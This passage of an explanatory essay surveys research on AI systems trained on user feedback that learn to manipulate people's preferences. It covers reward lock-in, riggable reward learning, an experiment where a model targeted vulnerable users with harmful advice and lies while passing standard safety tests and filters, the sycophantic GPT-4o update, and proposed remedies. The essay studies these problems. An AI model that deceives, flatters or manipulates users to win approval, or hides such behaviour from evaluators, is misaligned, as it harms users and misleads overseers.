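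| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, the best policy is always to show them. The system learns to change Bob without being asked to, because his state of mind affects future rewards and can be exploited like any other part of the environment. The paper argues that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because their reward is usually a click from the user as they are at that moment. A dinner assistant might similarly get the family to love the three dishes that are easiest to order.

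One could object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should score it at −10,000, and the influence would then take much longer to produce a net gain. But according to the paper, conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep escalating forever. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which philosophers and economists dispute.

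Influencing Bob raises the total reward only from the third step, so a developer might shorten the *horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. A proof in the paper supports this for simple cases in which the person has two possible states of mind, nothing is random and the influence can't be reversed. In these cases, if the best long-run average score after the influence is higher than the best without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

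But a short horizon can also encourage influence. Clickbait scores well at first but leaves the reader disillusioned later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will serve it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon, though, could let a system learn slower strategies, such as making people addicted, so no horizon length is safe for every kind of influence.

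### Scoring everything by the person's first preferences

A developer could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start, using the sum of R_θ_0(s_t, a_t). Training with a frozen reward model can do this, because the developer learns what people want at one point in time and then optimises for it. Simulated users with a fixed brief have a similar effect, because they judge the last conversation by the same standard as the first.

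This works well if the developer learns Bob's preferences while he is in his natural state, because the system will then leave him alone. If she learns them after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will show him conspiracy theories at every step. He would have gone back to his natural state if the system had done nothing, but the conspiracy theories prevent that. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*.

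If Bob returned to his natural state by accident, the best policy under this objective would be to convert him again, even though he now objects. A system trained with a simulated Bob who can't change would never learn to convert him on purpose. But it would still show him conspiracy theories at every step, which has the same effect.

Retraining won't necessarily stop the system from showing Bob conspiracy theories, because once he is locked in, he will tell the developer that he wants more of them. In this example, showing him conspiracy theories and leaving him alone are both performatively stable, since each leads Bob to prefer it.

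The paper's therapy example is closer to current training methods. A developer trains a reward model on Charlie's present preferences, then uses simulated conversations to train a chatbot to score well on that model. If Charlie currently approves of unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them for as long as he uses it, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

A thought experiment based on the cooking game Overcooked shows how a system could prevent someone from changing. The human player cares about the team's score and about which job they do. At first they like only delivering soups, but each onion they put in a pot makes them like handling onions more. A robot that scores everything by the player's initial preferences has an incentive to stop them from trying an onion, even when using it would help the team. A robot that maximises the player's approval at each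 moment has an incentive to block the plates until the player learns to like onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate.

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep encouraging him to write, although he will be unhappy at every later step.

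### Whose approval should count?

Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone scores 100 by his natural standard and −1,000 by his conspiracy-theorist standard. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −1,000 by the natural standard and 1,000 by the other. No policy is best by both standards, and the paper calls such cases *normatively ambiguous*.

Most people would side with natural Bob. But the paper gives another example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more, including when she is tired. Many people would side with energised Diana, or at least hesitate. The two examples are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the scores and the transition rule can favour both natural Bob over converted Bob and energised Diana over tired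 Diana.

Including the person's state of mind in the description of the world doesn't solve this. The developer could then write a single reward function, but she would still have to decide which Bob's scores to put in it.

The paper compares eight objectives that she might choose.

| Objective | Standard that scores each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
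| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval, even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in Bob's conspiracy theories or make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had at that time without the AI | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on improving people's preferences beyond their natural course |
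| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | A single standard the developer considers correct | Requires her to know which one is correct, and can still lead the person away from it |
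| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Under ParetoUD, the AI may act only if its policy does at least as well as inaction by each of those standards. The developer then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can beat by one standard without doing worse by another. This allows influence that every version of the person would accept. The dinner assistant could warn the family about nuts, assuming no future version of them would object. But Bob's system must leave him alone, because natural Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. The same rule stops the personal trainer from nudging Diana, since tired Diana objects.

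The paper concludes that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. This seems right as a claim about what can happen, since one bad example is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in general. But the examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the scores and judged which results were undesirable. They also assume that the developer knows all the person's possible standards and how the AI's actions would change them. This strengthens their conclusion, because the choice would be harder with less knowledge.

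Ordinary RLHF can resemble several of these objectives, depending on how one simplifies it. The paper compares it to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A persuasive or flattering answer can therefore change the judgement that determines its score. Still, people often help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of whose standard counts. The paper cites this as a reason to hope that AI systems could learn acceptable compromises.

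### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an ordinary training method would find harmful ways to win approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another language model gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on their behalf. The researchers then trained the Llama model to make replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, and repeated the process until the feedback stopped improving.

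The researchers' update method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single replies labelled good or bad, a kind of feedback companies can collect free from their users. They used about 128,000 different opening situations across four settings, and each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

| Setting | What tended to earn good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
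| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks so that the user would try it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The starting model behaved well in most of these settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues saw similar results with Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

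These settings involve more than attitude change. In the therapy setting, the model could earn approval just by finding out what the user already wanted to hear. The booking setting depends on a false belief the model gave the user. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case because the model's reply changes what the user does, and the user's enjoyment then raises the ratings for the rest of the conversation.

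Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the 2% of users who are vulnerable approve only of harmful encouragement, and the others only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets approval from 98% of users. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get 100%, so training rewards it for learning the difference. In the experiments, the vulnerable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when their backgrounds didn't include these hints.

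The harm is hard to find because the model targets vulnerable users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with a user population that was 2% vulnerable scored no differently from the original model. A developer who read 100 random conversations would see, on average, only two with a vulnerable user.

The researchers added ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those tests could therefore wrongly conclude that she had fixed the problem.

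The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried versions of this filter with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm score, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

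Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. The researchers let it write private notes before replying, and in them it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers warn that such notes may not reflect what produced the reply.

The users' reactions came from instructions the researchers had written, so this experiment shows what a system can learn if some people react in these ways, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues considered a version with real users too costly and ethically difficult, and they argue that even a small vulnerable minority would be enough to cause the problem. That argument is reasonable, but real people may give fewer clues about themselves than invented characters do. The experiment also provides little evidence about slow persuasion. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training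 became unstable and they found no significant increase in harm.

Repeated training can also make a model less safe without rewarding harmful behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained a model to answer as it would have if it had seen a simulated user's feedback. The simulated user praised the model for refusing harmful requests, but the share of harmful test requests the model complied with rose from 31% to as much as 64%. So a rise in harmful behaviour doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to win approval. The targeting in the therapy experiment is better evidence, because a general loss of safety training should have affected the other 98% of users too.

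### Feedback from real users: the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows why using feedback from real people may not be enough to avoid these problems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went out on 25 April and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

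Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes also weakened the influence of the main reward signal. OpenAI said the new signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up is less reliable evidence of a good response, since people may give one for flattery as readily as for help.

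OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't prevent the mistake. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company told its testers to concentrate on tone and style but didn't ask them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company also ran A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to the old and new versions, and the good results persuaded it to go ahead. If people like being flattered in the short term, such a test will favour the flattering model for the same reason the training did.

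Using feedback from real people avoids the error that comes from simulating their ratings, but the system still has an incentive to win approval by harmful means. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

The episode is weaker evidence that the model earned approval by changing people. Users may have already liked flattery, as many participants did in short human trials. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. This could mean that people's attitudes changed, or only that they gave quick ratings they would have reconsidered later. OpenAI also blamed several changes together, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from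 the thumbs-up data.

Real users did help to correct the mistake by complaining. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a small share of annoyed users could produce many complaints. But complaints are a poor safeguard when a system succeeds in changing what users want, because someone like Bob, once he has become a conspiracy theorist, complains only when the system stops showing him conspiracy theories.

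### When an AI cannot steer what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. The paper sets out formal conditions under which the agent can't steer this learning.

Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever answer the parent gives. The reward is 10 points for a child who should be a banker and 1 point for a child who should be a doctor, which makes banking the easier source of reward.

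If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor", they can choose their own reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. Write h for a complete history of what the agent does and sees, and P(R | h) for the probability that the process then gives to reward function R. The process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the history, this average is the same for every policy:

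expected reward function = sum over all h of P(h | policy) × sum over all R of P(R | h) × R

Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. Asking either parent then gives a 50% chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, which parent the child asks still determines the result.

The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. Here the reward function depends only on the environment, μ, and the agent's actions can do no more than reveal which environment it is in:

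P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

This holds if the parents always agree. The right career is then a fact about the child's world, and asking either parent is a way to discover it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still lead to strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

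Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function. But the counterpart leads to the same best behaviour, so using it instead doesn't stop the chess player from making the swap.

Riggable processes can be worse, because the agent may accept a loss by every standard it is considering. The child will still ask the mother if asking loses a point whichever career is right, since 9 points as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. The researchers also trained agents in a small grid where the agent could ask a parent or go straight to either career. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent went straight to banking for the money without asking, because it could then treat both careers as equally likely to be right. It earned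 4.9 points by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent that took the mother's answer as settled, without needing to ask, earned 0.9.

That better agent used a counterfactual, a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If a developer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a piece of paper in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If she instead tells it to maximise the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had turned the agent on, writing on the paper no longer helps.

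For Bob, this would mean using the standard he would have had without the recommender, much as the natural shifts objective does. The system would have no incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But the assistant could still make Derek a miserable poet, because Derek would have kept his ambition without it. An uninfluenceable process stops the AI from influencing what it learns about its goal, but the AI may still change the person while pursuing that goal.

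Making a learning process unriggable also makes it difficult to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, developers would have to define many things in advance. If the system learns by asking a parent, for example, they would have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one. The researchers leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to correct.

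## Which changes to training reduce the failure?

Most proposed remedies address response error by trying to make simulated people react more like real ones. A few try to remove a system's incentive to change people's attitudes. Researchers have tried only two of the newer methods below on real people, and both trials measured short interactions, so they can't show whether attitudes changed over months.

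### Learning from what people write and think

Suh and colleagues found that people preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real chats. But chat logs record what people wrote, not why they wrote it. *MIMESIS* tries to add the reasons. Its researchers, mostly at Meta, first trained two small models to predict users' next messages, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. They then used ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people also reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. From these reports, the simulator learned to write a thought before each message, which is hidden from the agent being trained while the message itself is shown.

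The last stage teaches the simulator 13 awkward habits. GPT-5.6 found them by reading the ThoughtTrace conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the person had never stated, and others include adding requirements halfway through and refusing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator practises as a customer contacting a support agent. In two-thirds of the conversations it has to act out one of the habits, and another language model scores the result:

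reward = (2 × habit shown + 1.5 × timing + 1 × naturalness + 0.5 × consistency with the facts) / 5

The reward halves if the simulated customer describes the habit instead of acting it out, for example by announcing that it is impatient.

The researchers then froze the simulator, trained agents with it, and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulated users. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The MIMESIS agents did better with each of the nine users, which is good evidence that they hadn't overfitted to one simulator. But all nine were language models, and no real people tested the agents.

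Another method raised the average to 31.1. A coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training gives more weight to the words in the original reply that become more likely once the agent has read the note. The agent therefore depends more on how closely the simulated thoughts resemble real ones.

*MIMESIS* also compares simulators with people on τ-bench. It reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading language models play the user. With purpose-built simulators, the success rate comes within 10.3 points of the figure for real users. However, Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If the figure for real users comes from that earlier study, part of the gap may be due to the stronger agent, and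 a simulator that brings GPT-5.5 down to 63.6% may be harder to please than real people.

Some of the 13 habits may also be reactions to the assistants people were using. Tennenholtz and colleagues found the same problem with labels such as "easily frustrated". MIMESIS assigns the habit before the conversation starts. Its timing score encourages the simulator to wait for a plausible moment, but an agent can't learn to avoid causing impatience if the simulated user will become impatient whatever the agent does.

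In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private thought and rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5. The researchers report that training an assistant on these ratings works about as well as training it on scores from a separate judge, and takes less than half the computation.

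But Gemini 3.1 Pro read the transcripts and wrote the thoughts and ratings that the simulators learned from. It classed 84.6% of users' reactions as neutral. A satisfied person and a disappointed one may both just ask their next question, so the rating is then a guess. Training on the thoughts and ratings also didn't make every part of the simulation more accurate. The largest simulator scored 69.9 for complaining when real users had complained, compared with 73.8 for a version trained without thoughts or ratings and 72.4 for a role-playing simulator of the same size.

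### Calibrating the simulator

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far a simulator's errors can mislead a developer. At each turn i of a conversation with H turns, take the difference between the simulated and real probability of every possible reply, ignore the signs and add them up. The average of this sum over real conversations is δ_i, and:

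gap between real and simulated total score ≤ largest score per turn × sum of (H − i) × δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1

Suppose the dinner assistant can earn up to 1 point per turn, and at every turn the simulated parent gives up 5% of the time while the real one gives up 10% of the time. The probabilities of giving up and of continuing each differ by 0.05, so each δ_i is 0.1. Over ten turns, the gap can be at most 5.5 points out of 10. Over 20 turns the limit is 21 points, which is more than the 20 the assistant can earn, so it rules nothing out. Errors early in the conversation count most because they affect all the later turns.

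Halving every δ_i halves the limit, which is a good reason to improve the simulator. But δ_i is an average over real people's conversations with the policy the developer wants to evaluate, so a simulator that is very accurate on old logs could have a large δ_i for a new policy. The developer can't measure that δ_i until some people have used the new policy.

To reduce the failure, the researchers fine-tune the simulator on recorded user messages before training the assistant with it. They also give the simulator the correct answer to the task, so it can detect the assistant's mistakes. They tested this with a small assistant that helps people with maths problems or edits documents.

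| How the assistant trained | Maths accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Replies to fixed, recorded conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Conversations with an uncalibrated simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Conversations with a calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The editing score measures how closely the final document's wording matches a target version. Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the assistant worse at editing. Wang and colleagues found that such simulators tend to accept bad work, so the assistant can earn approval without improving. In maths, the 2.2-point benefit of calibration is smaller than the variation between training runs.

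The paper presents calibration as a way to ground the simulator in human behaviour, but the recorded "users" in this experiment were simulated by a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B. No people took part in the test either. The result shows that a small simulator can become more useful for training by copying a larger one, but not how closely either resembles a person.

### More varied and difficult users

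Developers can also keep the simulator and vary its instructions. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an automatic search for instructions that make simulated users behave more like real ones. For each task, a program writes up to ten personas with the same goal but different ways of communicating. One might hold back an order number at first, or answer only one question at a time.

The researchers run conversations with these personas and measure 19 features, such as message length and how early the user gives identifying details. The program scores well if a classifier labels the simulated conversations as human, and if the personas cover the range of real users instead of all being angry. A language model then rewrites the program to improve its score, and the process repeats.

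The search started with users who were terse, sceptical, frustrated or ambiguous. Starting it with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users instead produced personas that were about as human-like. The difficult behaviour therefore seems to come more from the human data than from the researchers' assumptions. In a blind test, 16 people judged 80.4% of the resulting simulated users to be human, compared with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the default simulator.

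The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of an agent on successful conversations with the default simulator, and another on a mixture that included the new, varied personas. Then 36 people had 239 live chats with the two agents about retail and airline tasks. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of its chats, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. People reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the agent trained on the mixture and 18.6% of chats with the other.

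This is encouraging, but the trial was small. If each agent had half the chats, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the 6.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage was larger in an analysis that compared the agents within each task, with the odds of success roughly doubled. A language model also suggested what participants could say next during the chats, so they were not fully independent of simulation.

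### When less information does not help

Training with difficult users doesn't always prepare an agent for difficult people. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All* by changing only how much of the user's message reached the agent. They split each simulated reply into sentences and, with a fixed probability, replaced each sentence with a marker saying that it was inaudible. The simulated user kept the same goal and knowledge, and didn't know that anything was missing.

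The researchers trained agents with complete or masked replies and tested them with both. In the masked replies, each sentence had a 40% chance of being removed. The table shows the success rates of the larger of their two models on retail tasks from Tau2-Bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Tasks | Replies in training | Success with complete replies | Success with masked replies |
|---|---|---|---|
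| Tau2-Bench | Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Tau2-Bench | Masked | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| ToolWOZ | Complete | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| ToolWOZ | Masked | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with masked replies didn't improve agents' performance with masked users by more than the normal variation between runs. Masking less, mixing complete and masked replies, and increasing the masking gradually didn't reliably help either. On Tau2-Bench, training with masked replies also made the larger model perform worse with users whose replies were complete.

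Telling the agent to ask more questions didn't solve the problem either. On ToolWOZ, one such instruction made it ask five times as often after a masked reply but barely changed its success rate. The researchers also restarted conversations from points where an important detail had apparently gone missing. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 percentage points. Asking once for the reply to be repeated recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%. The agent therefore needed to notice which missing details mattered.

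Bao and colleagues got better results by changing the training algorithm. In their method, STAGPO, the agent keeps a hidden note of what the task requires, what information is missing and what its recent actions achieved. Training compares attempts that reached the same situation, so it can reward a useful question separately from a pointless repeated search. Standard training gives both the same credit if they occur in the same conversation. With masked users on ToolWOZ, the larger model succeeded 81.5% of the time with STAGPO and 74.8% with standard training.

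STAGPO still achieved 80.8% with masked users when it trained only with complete replies. Most of its advantage therefore came from learning more effectively rather than from practice with difficult users.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the live trial with varied personas. A terse customer in that trial could still give the order number when the agent asked for it, whereas masking can delete any sentence, including the answer to a good question. The persona study also trained its agent only on successful conversations, so every difficult customer in the training data came with an example of an agent handling them well. Still, Bao and colleagues' results show that a developer can't assume a harder simulation is better. Their test has a similar limitation, because real people who leave something out don't mark the gap with "inaudible".

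### Penalising changes in preferences

Better replies alone don't tell a system which changes in a person's wants it should avoid. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting those changes and including them in the training objective. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect records of what existing recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
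2. Train a model to infer the user's preferences at each step and predict their next choice. The developer has to supply the formula that connects preferences to choices.
3. Simulate a new recommender. The model infers the user's current preferences, the recommender offers some items, and the model predicts a choice. That choice joins the history, and the cycle repeats.
4. Choose some ways for preferences to develop that seem acceptable. The researchers call these *safe shifts*, and they use two. In one, people keep their initial preferences. In the other, preferences develop as they would if the recommender showed items at random.
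5. Train the new recommender to offer items that score well by the person's current preferences and by both baselines.

In the experiments, the three scores had equal weight:

training score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by preferences under random recommendations

A recommender can still change someone's tastes, but it gains less if the person would have disliked the recommendations without that change.

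The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever was easier to satisfy. They made some preferences more rewarding for a recommender than others, so that it could gain by manipulating users. The table shows how three recommenders' choices scored by each standard.

| Recommender's objective | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
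|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced long-term engagement by about 30%, but the recommendations then scored well by all three standards. These systems trained directly with the simulated users, but the penalised recommender did nearly as well when the researchers trained it with the learned model instead.

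But the learned model badly underestimated the harm from an unpenalised recommender. It predicted that this system's choices would score 1.48 by the preferences people would have had under random recommendations, when the correct value was −1.83. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, which is enough to choose between them. However, a developer who trusted the predicted score would have thought the unpenalised system was fairly harmless.

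The developer also decides which changes count as acceptable. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences of someone who knew about every item and could choose freely. In practice, they use random recommendations instead, which remove the recommender's influence over the selection but not the catalogue's. If half the dinners in a supermarket's catalogue are frozen pizza, random suggestions may teach the family to like frozen pizza, and the method will treat this as natural.

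The two baselines have the same problems as the initial-reward and natural-shifts objectives. Combining the baselines makes the result depend less on either one, but the developer then also has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless policies. No real people took part in the experiments, partly because the researchers needed to know users' true preferences to check whether the method worked.

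### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A person may approve of advice because it gave them false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to remove the incentive to create such hopes with a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the feedback.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping assistant falsely says that a particular television has it. The customer is pleased and rates the assistant highly. In hindsight simulation, a language model first predicts whether the customer will buy the television. The training program then reveals what happens, such as the customer discovering that the resolution is only 4K. The evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, judges the advice only after seeing this outcome, and the assistant trains on these judgements.

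Simulating the consequences can help even if the simulation is imperfect. If the model that predicts them doesn't see the assistant's sales talk, the assistant can't use that talk to make the prediction more optimistic and raise its score. But an evaluator who has to imagine the consequences may imagine the ones the assistant described.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the customer, predicting the outcomes and acting as the judge. They then recruited 200 people on Prolific to use shopping assistants trained with immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant for information and decided whether to buy something. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

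| Outcome | Immediate feedback in training | Hindsight feedback in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a suitable item was available for £400 gives 0.8. The regret rate is the share of people who chose to return their purchase.

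People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned the outcome. A developer who collected only the first rating would have missed a large difference in the assistants' usefulness. The benefit to real people is much clearer here than in the other experiments, but the task was simple. The assistants' replies came from a prepared set, and nobody spent their own money or had to use the television afterward.

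One objection to hindsight simulation is that it relies on another model of people. It has to predict what they will do with the advice and, when a language model acts as the judge, how they will feel about the result. Predicting whether someone will be happier a year after leaving their job is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

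In their mathematical model, the person's preferences are also fixed. The assistant can change what the person believes about the television, but not what they want from one. Hindsight therefore helps when the truth would disappoint someone, but it wouldn't help Bob, who rates conspiracy theories highly after they have changed him. If the simulation included that change, later feedback could even reward the system for causing it.

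### Trying a new policy in stages

All these methods still have to predict how people will react to a policy that nobody has used. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders will help their model generalise to a new one. They also point out that collecting data with unsafe policies is costly and risky. A small trial can provide some of the missing data while exposing fewer people to the policy.

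Suppose the reminder assistant sends one reminder a day and the newly trained version would send three. The developer could recruit 200 volunteers and randomly choose half of them to receive two a day. She would compare their reactions with the simulator's predictions, correct the simulator, and move to three only if the results were good. Smaller steps require less extrapolation from the simulator, but people might still tolerate two reminders and suddenly lose patience at three.

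She should also keep some people on the original policy of one reminder throughout. If she compares each policy only with the previous one, people whose attitudes have already changed will be judging the next change, as happened with the assistant that gradually stopped serving new dishes. This group also shows how people's wants develop without the new policy better than random recommendations do. The developer still has to decide whether that development is desirable.

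The trial has to last long enough for attitudes to change. If people lose patience with reminders gradually, a month could be too short to reveal the harm. But a developer who releases a new version every month will already have replaced the tested version by the time a three-month trial ends.

Such trials take many hours of participants' time. If everyone in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had attended every session, the conversations alone would have taken between 3,400 and 6,800 hours. A small trial may also miss rare harms. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random group of 100 people has a 13% chance of including none of them. It takes 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and even then, harm to one person would hardly change the group's average.

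Real participants also don't help much if the developer measures only their immediate reactions, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests. To detect attitude change, researchers could ask participants beforehand which changes they would welcome, then track their behaviour away from the AI as well as their ratings of it. Afterwards, the researchers could tell participants how they had changed relative to the comparison group and ask whether they were glad.

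Liang and colleagues simulate consequences partly because of the "material and ethical difficulties" of exposing real people to them. These difficulties are worse when a trial may change what people want. Someone can consent to a possible change, but their wants may already have changed by the time they decide whether to stay in the trial. Leaving might not undo the effects, and someone like Bob wouldn't ask to leave. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance what would stop the trial, and let someone outside the trial enforce that decision.

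Vulnerable people are especially hard to include fairly. Excluding them protects them during the trial, but they then encounter the policy after launch without anyone having checked how it affects people like them. Cancelling the trial doesn't protect them either if the developer launches the policy anyway. Far more people would then be exposed to it, probably with no comparison group for measuring how it had changed them.
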